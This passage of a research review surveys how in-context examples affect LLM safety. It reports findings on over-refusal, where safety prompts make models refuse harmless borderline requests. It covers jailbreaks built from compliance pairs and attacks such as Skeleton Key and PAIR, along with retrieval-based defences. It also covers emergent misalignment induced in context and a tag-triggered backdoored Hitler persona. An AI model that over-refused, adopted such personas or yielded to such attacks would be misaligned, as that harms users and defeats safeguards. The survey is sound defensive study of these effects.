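OLMo's developers publish versions of the model from partway through its training, so Dai and Patel could check when its response to benign pairs changed. After supervised fine-tuning, β₂ was +0.09, so 32 benign pairs raised the odds of harmful compliance by about 38%. The next stage, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the weights to favour the better of two responses to the same request. After it, β₂ was −0.01 and no longer significant. A final stage of reinforcement learning reduced compliance overall but left β₂ almost unchanged.

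After supervised fine-tuning, refusal seems to have been linked to general cooperativeness, so examples of helpfulness also weakened refusal. Preference optimisation removed that link, although results from one model family can't show whether the method or its training data was responsible. Preference optimisation also didn't produce dilution in OLMo, so it can't fully explain the dilution in Llama and Gemma.

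A developer who adds benign pairs to prevent over-refusal could therefore make some models more willing to answer harmful requests. The risk seems greatest for models that have had only supervised fine-tuning. Dai and Patel did not test base models, which need benign pairs most.

### The latest examples count most

The next experiment used 32 benign and 32 compliance pairs in five different orders. In the three susceptible models, compliance was highest when the compliance pairs came last. It was lower when the two kinds alternated or came in random order, and lowest when the compliance pairs came first or between two halves of the benign pairs. Moving the compliance pairs from first to last raised compliance by about 35 points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. Order had little effect on GPT-OSS-20B.

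Putting the compliance pairs in the middle left 16 benign pairs just before the final request, and putting them first left 32. The two arrangements gave nearly the same result, so a fairly short run of benign pairs at the end gave most of the benefit.

Order mattered even when benign pairs outnumbered compliance pairs. With 16 compliance pairs and 48 benign pairs, Gemma answered 51.1% of harmful requests when the compliance pairs came last, but only 22% to 32% in the other orders. When compliance pairs outnumbered benign ones by three to one, the rate was slightly higher when the two kinds alternated (72.5%), which also leaves some compliance pairs near the end, than when the compliance pairs all came last (68.3%).

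Wei and colleagues tested refusal pairs against compliance pairs on Vicuna, always placing the refusal pairs first. If refusal pairs follow the pattern these results show for benign pairs, that order put them at a disadvantage.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes one way that order effects can arise. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some heads draw on the examples that match the new input and give more weight to late ones. Others, which the paper calls brakes, cancel that bias. When the researchers disabled 24 brakes, the model favored whichever label came last. Training Qwen3-4B for 400 steps on prompts with many examples did not strengthen its brakes. These results show that a bias toward recent examples can come from an imbalance between the two groups of heads, but the tests used simple labels and did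 not establish whether the same happens with refusals.

The recency effect also appears with written instructions. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) put pairs of conflicting instructions inside realistic prompts, and models followed the later instruction more than half the time in 25 of 26 combinations of model and reasoning mode. But *AMEL* (2026) studied how a slanted conversation history affects a model's judgments and found that the slanted turns had about the same effect at the start, at the end or spread throughout. Developers therefore can't assume that the last examples will have the most influence in every task.

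### Copying a format without complying

Examples show a model both which requests to answer and how to word its responses. To separate the two, Dai and Patel began every example response with the same short phrase, either a neutral label or a cheerful agreement to help, and counted how often the model copied it.

With equal numbers of benign and compliance pairs, Llama copied the neutral label in 86.9% of its refusals and the agreement in 51.5%, so it often began by agreeing to help and then refused. Gemma copied the agreement in 52.1% of its compliant responses but in only 0.1% of its refusals. OLMo was between Llama and Gemma, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to give a standard refusal and ignore the format.

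As the share of compliance pairs increased from a quarter to three quarters, Llama's compliance rate rose from 10.5 percentage points below its no-example rate to 17 points above it. But Llama copied the neutral label in 86% to 92% of its responses throughout. Copying the form of the examples is therefore poor evidence that a model has adopted the behaviour they show.

The opening phrase of agreement could still affect compliance. Adding it to the example responses raised compliance by 9 to 16 points in Llama and OLMo but lowered compliance by 19 to 23 points in Gemma. Dai and Patel suggest that the phrase may have made Gemma more cautious or disrupted how it normally writes when it complies.

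The first few tokens often decide whether a response is safe, but these results show that Llama could open by agreeing and still refuse. A method that scores only the opening words would get many of those responses wrong.

### When narrow examples cause broad misalignment

Examples of one bad behaviour can also change a model's answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Researchers first found it in models fine-tuned on narrow data.

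In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) produced emergent misalignment in Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen models using only examples in the prompt. With 16 narrow examples, the models gave misaligned answers to harmless, unrelated questions in 1% to 24% of cases, depending on the model and the subject of the examples. Two examples were sometimes enough. Larger models were typically more susceptible, and explicit reasoning did not reliably prevent misaligned answers.

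The researchers explain this as a conflict between being safe and following the context. Telling models to put safety first reduced misalignment and telling them to put the context first increased it, which supports this explanation. If they are right, a model that is better at learning from examples would be easier for both developers and attackers to steer with prompts.

How the harmful text is presented also matters. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same eight pieces of risky financial or sporting advice either as an assistant's answers to a user or as documents to consult. They repeated this with ten sets of advice and asked 64 broad questions each time.

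Misalignment was 30.0 points higher with the financial advice as examples than as documents, and 31.6 points higher with the sporting advice. With documents it stayed below 1%. The gap remained when the researchers kept only the 35 questions furthest from money, danger and health:

| Advice in the prompt | Misaligned answers, as examples | Misaligned answers, as documents |
|---|---|---|
| Risky finance | 28.6% | 1.1% |
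| Extreme sports | 31.4% | 1.4% |

Gemini responded to the harmful text as behaviour to continue, not just as something it had read. The question-and-answer layout did not cause the misalignment, since it had no effect when a label presented the pairs as examples of what not to do or as cases involving somebody else. But misalignment rose from zero to 68% when the prompt asked the model to continue in the style of the harmful documents.

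This suggests that a developer can safely show a model a bad response if the prompt clearly marks it as bad. But Liu and colleagues tested the labels on only one model with one kind of advice, and several other frontier and open models showed no gap between examples and documents in the first place.

### Personas inferred from harmless facts

The examples don't have to contain bad behaviour either, as Berczi and colleagues showed with their harmless facts about Hitler. They measured the drop in Llama 3.3 70B's alignment score on five questions, including one about what it would do as ruler of the world. On a wider set of 38 questions, the score fell less, from about 91 to 74, because many of the added questions were unlikely to bring out the persona.

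The effect varied with the model and the character. With 32 facts, Llama's alignment score on the five questions fell to between 20 and 30, while GPT-4.1's stayed at 70 to 80 even though it usually identified as Hitler. GPT-4.1 was much more susceptible to the killer robot from the 1984 film *The Terminator*. After a single example, its answers matched the evil version of the character about 44% of the time.

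In a later, larger study of nine personas and thirteen models, Kim, Berczi and Ududec found that a model adopted a persona at least half the time after seeing 3 to 10 facts about it. Harmless personas caused almost no misalignment, but models that adopted harmful ones expressed those personas' characteristic views on unrelated questions in up to 80% of cases. So the danger depends on which persona the facts describe.

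Examples of good behaviour can also make a model behave worse. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4.1 to answer as Hitler only when the text carried a particular tag, then put ordinary assistant answers in its prompt. The share of tagged questions on which the model identified as Hitler fell from 60% to zero when those answers had the tag, but rose to 72% when they didn't. The researchers think the model kept separate estimates for tagged and untagged text, so good answers without the tag made the tag a clearer sign of the persona.

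A developer's refusal pairs could run into the same problem. If a model has learned to behave badly only under some condition, refusal examples without that condition may leave the bad behavior unchanged, or may even make the model distinguish more sharply between when the condition is present and when it is absent. The experiment involved a persona, not refusals, so this is only a possibility.

Examples may not change a model deeply. In the comments on *in context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, a revised version of the post by Berczi and colleagues, a reader reported that when they put 15 of the facts into a single user message, Llama 3.3 70B sometimes replied that the user seemed to be piecing together someone's profile. One of the researchers answered that they had seen similar behaviour, and that personas produced by examples are largely role-play.

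Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with historical figures such as Darwin. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, then applied it to false statements that the figures would have believed. Biographical examples changed what the model said but barely changed how it represented the truth of those statements, while fine-tuning that caused emergent misalignment changed both.

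If refusal pairs work in the same way, they may get a model to play the role of a careful assistant without changing its underlying dispositions much, and a later set of examples could then replace that role with another. Dangerous instructions can still harm a user even if the model was only playing a role when it gave them.

### What happens as instructions multiply

Developers often respond to a gap in a prompt by adding another rule or example. Madan and Subramanian, in *In-Context Alignment at Scale* (2025), tested how well models take in new facts and rules from a prompt, especially ones that contradict what they learned in training. Larger models generally did better, but their accuracy also fell as the number of new facts grew. Models often relied on superficial cues and struggled with questions that required inference.

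Position had little effect overall in these tests, but when the rules resembled one another, models attended more reliably to those at the beginning and end of the prompt. Refusal pairs also resemble one another, so those in the middle of a long series might have the least influence. That would differ from Dai and Patel's experiment, where examples at the beginning had no such advantage.

Other studies have measured the decline. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, gave GPT-4o mini lists of word-replacement rules to apply to meaningless text, and estimated that it could handle about 37 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. The paper also reviews earlier research, including a 2025 test in which the best of 20 models followed only 68% of 500 simple instructions. In another study it reviews, five models given 80 rules broke at least one in almost every answer.

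Following every rule at once is much harder than following each one most of the time. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models with up to 12 requirements. One model that met each of eight requirements about 41% of the time met all eight in 5.7% of cases. Even the strongest model met all of its requirements less than 50% of the time when given seven.

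Two findings in Kutomanov's review are more encouraging for safety prompts. When researchers gave models a difficult task alongside their instructions, prohibitions held up better than other kinds of requirement. In long conversations, repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share that models fulfilled by an average of 22.3 percentage points.

These studies tested separate instructions, whereas refusal pairs can all illustrate the same rule. Additional pairs may then reinforce the earlier ones instead of competing with them, as additional compliance pairs did in Llama, OLMo and Gemma. Pairs that each show a different exception, such as a borderline question the model should answer, are closer to separate instructions and may be harder to combine.

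## Random examples compared with selected ones

Although a prompt holds only a few example pairs, random pairs gave a large part of the benefit of selected ones in most tests so far, provided they came from a well-made pool. But those tests mainly measured polite conversation, instruction following or text classification, and very few measured refusal.

### Four ways to choose

A developer usually starts with a pool of requests and good responses, and can choose from it in four ways:

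- At random, either once for all requests or afresh for each one. In-Context Defense draws its refusal pairs once.
- By hand, with the same few examples for every request, as in URIAL.
- By similarity, with a program that looks up the examples closest to each new request, as in Han's method.
- By search, which means testing many candidate prompts and keeping the one with the highest score.

A search can't cover every possibility. With a pool of 4,000 examples, there are about 64 billion ways to fill three places in order.

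Similarity methods differ in what they compare. BM25, an older formula from search engines, compares words. It gives each stored example the score

Σ IDF(w) × f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + bL)),

summed over the words w in the new request. Here f is the number of times w occurs in the example, IDF(w) is larger for rarer words, L is the example's length divided by the average length, and k and b are constants. A shared rare word therefore counts for more than a shared common one, repeating a word adds less each time, and long examples gain no advantage from length alone.

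The other common method compares sentence embeddings. A small model turns each text into a list of numbers, trained so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then picks the examples whose lists, u, have the highest cosine similarity to the request's list, v:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

BM25 might match a question about killing a Python process with one about killing a neighbour, because both contain "kill". A good embedding model should rank other questions about computing higher, even if they share no words with the request.

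### Retrieved and random examples in early chatbots

In 2023, Meade and colleagues compared random selection, BM25 and sentence embeddings as ways to choose examples. The examples came from the training set of ProsocialDialog, about 42,000 short conversations in which someone says something unsafe and gets a constructive reply. They put up to ten of these before a new conversation and had a model write the next response. Most of the tests used OPT, a family of base models from Meta, and a classifier judged whether each response was safe.

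On new conversations from ProsocialDialog, the share of safe responses rose with the number of examples for every model size and selection method. BM25 and embeddings both did better than random selection. The results varied more on DiaSafety, a separate collection of provocative remarks, where BM25 was not clearly better than random. The researchers suggest that a single remark provided too little information for retrieval. According to an appendix, however, retrieval beat random selection in every setting, so the paper is inconsistent on this point.

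On DiaSafety, ten examples chosen by embedding raised OPT-6.7B's share of safe responses from 57.8% to 77.6%. Fine-tuning the same model on safe conversations gave 74.2%, and a method that guided each word with a safety classifier gave 79.8%. Random examples also reduced toxicity substantially.

The quality scores for OPT-30B on ProsocialDialog show how much of the change came from having any examples at all:

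| Ten examples chosen by | Word overlap with a reference response (higher is better) | Similarity among the model's own responses (lower is more varied) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 19.2 | 5.6 | 22.2 |
| Random draw | 22.6 | 13.1 | 26.6 |
| BM25 | 23.5 | 13.4 | 25.1 |
| Embeddings | 24.8 | 12.3 | 30.6 |

Random examples raised word overlap about three fifths as much as examples chosen with embeddings did, although longer responses may account for some of the difference. All three methods made the model's responses much more alike, so the loss of variety seems to come from showing examples in a single style, however the developer chooses them.

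Human raters compared OPT-30B's responses with and without ten examples retrieved by embedding. On ProsocialDialog, the responses made with examples won 71% to 9% on being prosocial and 54% to 14% on coherence, but lost 35% to 46% on being engaging. On DiaSafety, they won on all three, including 54% to 27% on being engaging. According to the paper's abstract, the responses became safer without becoming less engaging, but this is true of only one of the two datasets. The raters agreed little about which responses were engaging. No raters compared responses made with retrieved examples to responses made with random ones.

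Further tests suggest that the model mostly picked up a general way of responding from the examples. Drawing them from a pool of only ten conversations still lowered toxicity substantially, even though every ten-example prompt would then contain the same conversations. Swapping the safe replies among the examples did not make the results worse, so a reply did not have to fit the remark before it. Ordinary conversations helped less than safe replies to unsafe remarks.

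The order of the examples made little difference in the chatbot study, whereas Dai and Patel found large effects of order with benign and compliance pairs. The two results are compatible because the examples in the chatbot study all showed the same kind of behaviour and so did not conflict with each other.

### Refusals matched to the attack

The chatbot study measured toxicity in models that are now old. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested retrieved refusal pairs on safety-trained models. The pool began with 50,000 plainly worded harmful requests and refusals. When a new attack appears, the developer disguises some harmful requests in the same way, pairs them with refusals and adds them to the pool. For each user request, an embedding model retrieves the closest pairs, usually four.

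The researchers tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They treated the last three attacks in the table as new and added 100 examples of each to the pool. The figures are average attack success rates.

| Attack | No defence | In-Context Defense | Retrieved refusal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred GCG | 34.9% | 9.9% | 2.5% |
| Fifty compliance pairs | 45.4% | 20.3% | 7.4% |
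| PAIR | 33.3% | 21.5% | 15.9% |
| Translation into Marathi | 13.3% | 1.7% | 0% |
| ReNeLLM, which nests the request in another task | 58.3% | 20.3% | 9.7% |
| Skeleton Key, which asks for a warning instead of a refusal | 53.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |

Retrieved pairs did better on average than random ones against every attack. A smaller test suggests that this was partly because they matched the attack. Against Skeleton Key, fixed refusal pairs disguised with ReNeLLM, a different attack, left attack success at 42.5%, no better than undisguised pairs.

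However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because Chen and colleagues also put written instructions to answer safely before and after the retrieved pairs. The original In-Context Defense has no such instructions. A fairer test would keep them and replace the retrieved pairs with the same number of random ones.

Every example in the pool also pairs a harmful request with a refusal, so even a harmless request retrieves the harmful ones most similar to it. Someone who asks how to kill a Python process could get a prompt full of refusals to help with killing. Selecting by similarity might therefore cause more over-refusal than random selection, especially on borderline prompts. Chen and colleagues tested ordinary performance only on coding, maths and general knowledge, where average scores changed little. Adding benign pairs on similar subjects to the pool might reduce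 the risk, but they did not try it.

### Random examples from a curated pool

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) has the most direct comparison of random and hand-written examples for base models. Zhao and colleagues drew three random examples from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 requests and answers that GPT-4-Turbo wrote to cover varied combinations of skills. They put these in a base model's prompt, kept URIAL's written rules, and repeated the draw five times.

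On the first turn of MT-Bench, the random triplets matched URIAL's three examples on Mistral-7B-v0.2 and beat them on Llama-3.1-8B. The random triplets did better on both models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares answers to 805 requests with GPT-4-Turbo's and corrects for length. With random triplets, Mistral won 12.5% of comparisons and Llama won 11.6%, compared with 8.2% and 7.3% with URIAL's examples. Without examples, both base models won about 3%.

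These examples were drawn at random from SkillMix, a carefully made dataset. When the researchers drew triplets from Evol-Instruct, a larger dataset of lower quality, the first-turn scores fell below URIAL's. The makers of SkillMix had therefore already done much of the selection when they chose what to include.

The study does not test refusal. It uses MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, which measure how well a model follows ordinary instructions, and the researchers mention safety only as a subject for other work. The version of URIAL printed in the paper also lacks the refusal pair that Lin and colleagues described. Its examples are about renewable energy, an arithmetic problem and deep-frying a turkey.

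Zhao and colleagues also tested what the examples have to contain. They mismatched questions and answers in URIAL's prompt and scored the results on the first turn of MT-Bench:

| Examples in the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions with their correct answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Answers to other questions of the same type | 6.24 | 6.26 |
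| Answers to questions of a different type | 4.13 | 3.73 |

The answers alone gave nearly the full benefit, but answers of the wrong type gave much worse results than no examples. Mismatched answers did more harm here than in the chatbot study, probably because a constructive reply to one offensive remark often suits another, while a recipe doesn't answer a maths problem. Refusals may fall in between, since a short, general refusal could follow almost any harmful request, but one that explains a particular danger suits far fewer.

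### How decoding settings affect the comparison

How much examples help, as measured, also depends on how the software picks each token. At a temperature of 0, it always picks the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable ones more often. A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. Lin and colleagues tested URIAL with a temperature of 0 and a repetition penalty of 1.15. These settings differ from MT-Bench's usual ones.

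Zhao and colleagues varied these settings on Mistral-7B-v0.2 and measured first-turn MT-Bench scores. The table shows results when sampling from all tokens. A penalty of 1 means no penalty.

| Model | Temperature 0, penalty 1.15 | Temperature 0, penalty 1 | Temperature 1, penalty 1.15 | Temperature 1, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no examples | 6.61 | 5.91 | 1.78 | 3.61 |
| Base model with URIAL | 7.00 | 7.04 | 2.39 | 6.17 |
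| Fine-tuned version | 7.62 | 7.78 | 7.48 | 7.74 |

With URIAL's own settings, the examples and rules added only 0.39 points to the base model's score. Without the repetition penalty, they added 1.13 at a temperature of 0 and 2.56 at a temperature of 1. The measured difference between two sets of examples could therefore be small under one setting and large under another. The fine-tuned model's score hardly changed across these settings, so developers of base models have more reason to check theirs.

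### Searching for better examples

Zhao and colleagues next tried to improve URIAL with a greedy search, which keeps the best option at each step without revisiting earlier choices. They added each of 100 random SkillMix examples in turn to URIAL's three, ran MT-Bench with every resulting prompt, and kept the example whose prompt scored highest on the first turn. They then looked for a fifth and a sixth example in the same way, from a smaller set of candidates.

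| Prompt | Mistral, MT-Bench | Llama, MT-Bench | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Llama, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL | 7.00 | 6.95 | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| URIAL and one found example | 7.52 | 7.61 | 7.5% | 8.6% |
| URIAL and two found examples | 7.47 | 7.77 | 7.8% | 8.2% |
| URIAL and three found examples | 7.43 | 7.81 | 8.6% | 8.2% |

The first example found by the search gave most of the gain on MT-Bench. It alone matched the best score from random examples, which stopped improving the score once the prompt contained about 20 to 30 of them. A search can therefore save a lot of space in the prompt. But a random example would often have helped too, since most of the 100 candidates improved the score.

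The gains from search were smaller and less consistent on AlpacaEval than on MT-Bench. On AlpacaEval, URIAL with the found examples scored below three random SkillMix examples without URIAL. The search had chosen examples by their scores on the same 80 MT-Bench conversations used in the final test, although with a different judge, so some of its apparent advantage probably comes from overfitting to those conversations.

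Search may be more useful when the pool is uneven. Examples found by searching Evol-Instruct raised Mistral's MT-Bench score from 6.99 to 7.69, although random triplets from that pool had done worse than URIAL. The same examples did not reliably help other models. Two of them raised the score of a version of Llama-2-7B from 5.19 to 5.57, but using three lowered it to 5.10. On the much larger Mixtral-8x22B, using two lowered the score from 8.28 to 7.79, while using three raised it to 8.58.

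Hand-written examples may have the same limitation. URIAL beat the official fine-tuned version on the first turn in only two of nine pairs of models, those for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1. Lin and colleagues had used both models in their original study. Zhao and colleagues suggest that URIAL may do worse on newer models because nobody considered those models when choosing the examples.

An alternative that takes less compute is to draw random sets of examples and predict which will work. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Easier to Judge than to Find*, ran a model on training questions with many random sets and recorded which sets led to correct answers. They used the results to train small models to predict whether a given set will work for a given question. For a new question, their program draws sets at random and uses the first one predicted to work.

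If a random set of examples works for a given question with probability ρ, at least one of K random sets works with probability 1 − (1 − ρ)^K. When ρ is 0.3, at least one of five sets works about 83% of the time. On five text-classification tasks, Llama 3 8B averaged 66.4% accuracy with no examples, 73.3% with a random set, 74.8% with BM25 and 77.6% with the judged sets, so random examples again gave more than half of the gain from the judged sets.

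Each random set in that study contained exactly one example of every class. An equivalent alignment prompt would contain fixed numbers of refusal and benign pairs, with each kind drawn at random. The method would be harder to apply to refusal because the judge needs to know whether each response was correct, which can be a matter of opinion when the request is borderline.

### The same examples used for training

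A developer with a few good examples could fine-tune the base model on them instead of putting them in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues compared the two methods using random samples of the same size from SkillMix. On Mistral, the first-turn scores were almost identical up to 50 examples, and beyond that fine-tuning kept improving. On Llama, putting examples in the prompt did better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 to match the best score from prompting.

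Fine-tuning was better on the second turn of the conversation, where adding more examples to the prompt made the base models worse. This seems to be partly because the examples were all single exchanges. When the researchers added a second turn to each of URIAL's examples, Llama's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, though Mistral's rose only from 5.55 to 5.68. A developer who wants refusals to last over a conversation might try examples in which the user asks again after the first refusal, but this study did not test them.

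With URIAL in the prompt, Mistral's predictions differed from the base model's mainly in the first few tokens of an answer, whereas after fine-tuning on only three examples they differed throughout. The URIAL result agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that examples have most of their effect in the first ten tokens.

Random and planned selection of safety examples have been compared directly only in fine-tuning. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) studies how to keep a model safe while a developer trains it for another purpose. Its best method picks refusal examples spread across different categories of harm. With 150 safety examples, the average harmfulness score was 1.19 for this method and 1.48 for a random sample, compared with 2.37 with no safety examples. With 500, attack success was 7.8% for this method and 8.7% for a random sample, a difference within the margin of error.

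In training with 150 examples, random sampling reduced harmfulness about three quarters as much as selection did. A large random sample tends to cover most categories by chance, so selection matters less as the sample grows. A random draw of three examples for a prompt could easily miss something important. This is a reason to expect selection to matter more in prompts, but the training result can't confirm it.

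### Examples chosen for a group's values

All the methods so far assume that everyone would agree on the right response. In *SPICA*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) allowed for disagreement. They collected controversial questions, such as whether one should believe in God, and worked with four groups of Americans, divided by political party and by whether they took part in religious activities. Members of each group rated five kinds of response: a refusal, a brief factual answer, a detailed factual answer, a survey of several views, and an answer that takes a side.

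SPICA scores each stored question on its similarity to the new one and on two further measures. Stability is high when members of a group agree in their ratings. Contrast is high when individual members rate some kinds of response much higher than others. The formula is a weighted sum,

score = w_d × distance + w_s × stability + w_c × contrast + c,

with weights fitted so that a low score predicts a good match between the group's preferences on the stored question and on the new one. A question on which the group has firm, shared views can therefore be chosen over one that is slightly more similar.

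The researchers also varied what each example showed. Some prompts included only the response the group preferred, while others also included the one it liked least, labelled as inappropriate. On GPT-4o, showing both responses gave the best result, scoring 0.10 points higher on a five-point scale than using no examples. Showing only the preferred response scored 0.04 points below that no-example baseline. None of the formats reliably helped Llama 3 8B.

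The final test used 75 new questions. With GPT-4o, examples chosen by similarity alone raised ratings by 0.019 points, and SPICA with contrasting responses raised them by 0.072. The difference between the two methods was not significant over all four groups together, only for non-religious Republicans, at 0.16 points. Similarity alone made the answers worse for both Republican groups. The two methods differed in both selection and format, so the test can't show which of these helped.

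Contrasting responses could help reduce over-refusal. A developer could show a borderline question with a helpful answer marked as appropriate and a refusal marked as inappropriate, which gives the model more information than the answer alone. Unwanted refusals also count as errors in SPICA's ratings. However, the study reports how appropriate people found the answers, not how often the model refused, and it includes no comparison with random examples.

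### The missing comparison

No known study directly compares how well random and hand-picked sets of refusal and benign pairs in a prompt get a model both to refuse harmful requests and to help with harmless ones. The result would also depend on the mix of pairs in the pool sampled at random. If half the pool consists of refusal pairs, a quarter of random sets of three contain only one kind of pair. If one pair in twenty is a refusal, about 86% of such sets contain no refusal. A hand-picked set could do better than these just by including both kinds, so a fair test would give the random and hand-picked sets the same mixture.

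Comparing random examples with selected ones would also need many random draws. *SIA* (2025), a study of models that accept images, used prompts with two fixed safe examples and three random unsafe ones. With the same three unsafe examples for every test question, Gemma3-IT-4B had an average safety score of 69.5%, which varied by 5.5 points between draws. With a new draw for each question, the average was 71.0% and the variation was 3.45 points. A single lucky or unlucky set could therefore hide a real difference of several points. The unsafe examples came from the same collection as the test questions, and the study had no hand-picked set for comparison.

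Huang and colleagues also varied each part of URIAL's prompt and found that changing the examples significantly affected how well the models were aligned. The choice of examples is therefore worth testing, but this result doesn't show that hand-picked examples work better than random ones.

Hand-picking examples plausibly helps near the boundary between harmful and harmless requests. A developer can include a borderline question with a helpful answer, which a random draw of benign pairs usually won't contain. None of the studies above measures how much including such an example would reduce over-refusal.

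The rest of the prompt would also have to stay the same. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, added examples to two kinds of system prompt. Safety rose by an average of 2.0 points when the prompt described the model as a safe assistant, but fell by 6.6 points when it gave the model the task of answering safely. They argue that examples reinforce a role but distract the model from a task. But longer prompts should draw attention away from both kinds of instruction, so distraction alone doesn't explain why safety rose in one case and fell in the other.

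Carefully selected examples can also fail when the rules are complicated. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024) used five handwritten examples for each of several detailed safety policies, which specified what content an application should allow. The model did not follow the policies reliably, and writing good examples for each new policy took considerable work.

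## What the gain in safety costs in helpfulness

A safety prompt can make a model less helpful in four ways. The model may refuse harmless requests, answer them less fully or accurately, or get more answers wrong on tasks with a checkable solution, such as maths problems. The prompt also adds tokens to every request, which makes responses slower and more expensive. A prompt can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, the tests behind the claim that In-Context Defense doesn't make a model less helpful measured task accuracy and answer quality but included no borderline prompts.

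### How XSTest measures over-refusal

XSTest's method comes from software testing, where programmers check a program with small sets of inputs, each aimed at one possible fault. Röttger and colleagues wrote the safe prompts by hand in ten groups, including words with two meanings, figurative language and historical events. If a model fails mostly in one group, its developers know what kind of confusion to look for. XSTest also includes unsafe prompts, to catch models that avoid over-refusal by answering everything.

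One safe prompt asks why black beans should never be president, a nonsense question that sounds like one about excluding a group of people. Zhang and colleagues report that a model with In-Context Defense refused on the grounds that it couldn't give guidance on racial discrimination. A model with a different defence answered that presidents must be human and meet age and residency requirements, and that black beans don't qualify.

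Most of the safe prompts are as clear as this one. According to *CourtGuard* (2026), which proposes a way to judge requests against written policies, disputes over XSTest's labels should be rare. They should arise mainly over safe prompts that are also sensitive, such as some questions about privacy.

A Stanford collection of results for 81 models lists XSTest, the test by Röttger and colleagues, as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models. Harder sets of harmless prompts can reveal over-refusal that XSTest misses. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, added one sentence to the system prompt of three Qwen3 models, telling them not to answer questions that violate regulations. They measured safety on five sets of harmful requests and over-refusal on five sets of harmless ones,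 including XSTest and the hard part of OR-Bench. Each cell gives the result without the sentence, then with it.

| Model | Safe responses to harmful requests, average | Over-refusal on XSTest | Over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.7% → 77.9% | 3.2% → 4.4% | 19.8% → 41.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.9% → 84.2% | 3.2% → 4.8% | 15.1% → 40.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.8% → 88.7% | 3.6% → 5.2% | 15.6% → 46.9% |

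A developer who checked only XSTest would conclude that the one-sentence instruction barely increased refusals, but it more than doubled them on OR-Bench-Hard. A small rise on XSTest is therefore weak evidence that a safety prompt won't make a model refuse many more borderline requests. The experiment didn't test example pairs, but refusal pairs could also cause an increase that XSTest misses.

### In-Context Defense and goal prioritisation on newer models

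In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang and colleagues tested 11 defences, including In-Context Defense and goal prioritisation, on six small open models. The goal prioritisation prompt combines a safety-first rule with one harmful and one harmless example. GPT-4o mini classified each response as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal, and the researchers checked 200 of its labels by hand.

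For safety, they used the unsafe prompts from XSTest. The table gives the percentage that each model failed to reject.

| Model | No defence | In-Context Defense | Goal prioritisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 18.1 | 13.0 | 7.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 31.5 | 26.0 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5 | 6.5 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 15.0 | 15.6 | 18.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.1 | 12.5 | 11.5 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 28.0 | 35.0 | 10.6 |

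In-Context Defense made three models safer and three less safe, but most of the changes are small. Out of 200 unsafe prompts, Llama gave two more safe responses with the defence and Qwen gave one fewer. Even the larger changes could be due to chance. If the runs with and without the defence were independent samples, chance alone could change Phi's and Mistral's scores by about nine percentage points and DeepSeek's by about seven. Both runs used the same prompts, so the real margin is probably narrower.

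Goal prioritisation had much larger effects in both directions. It cut the unsafe answers of DeepSeek, Phi and Mistral by more than half but more than tripled Llama's. Llama-2 had needed a separate version of the prompt, which suggests that the prompt's layout suits some models badly.

These prompts were plainly worded, but both methods are meant to stop disguised requests, so the results don't measure how well either method resists jailbreaks. They do show that a refusal in the prompt doesn't reliably make a model more cautious about harmful requests in general.

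To measure over-refusal, Zhang and colleagues used the safe prompts from XSTest. The next table gives the percentage of these prompts that each of five models fully refused. It leaves out partial refusals because the paper doesn't count them consistently. For Phi and Qwen, some full and partial rates add up to more than 100%, so the partial rate must include full refusals, but for Gemma and Mistral the partial rate is sometimes lower than the full rate, so it can't include them.

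The last three columns measure how well each model told unsafe prompts from safe ones, using a formula from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of unsafe prompts that the model refuses, F is the share of safe prompts that it refuses, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that refused safe and unsafe prompts equally often would have a d′ of zero. A defence that only made a model more likely to refuse prompts of both kinds would raise H and F together and leave d′ roughly unchanged.

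| Model | Over-refusal, no defence | Over-refusal, In-Context Defense | Over-refusal, goal prioritisation | d′, no defence | d′, In-Context Defense | d′, goal prioritisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6.8 | 11.7 | 20.9 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.8 | 3.6 | 16.4 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
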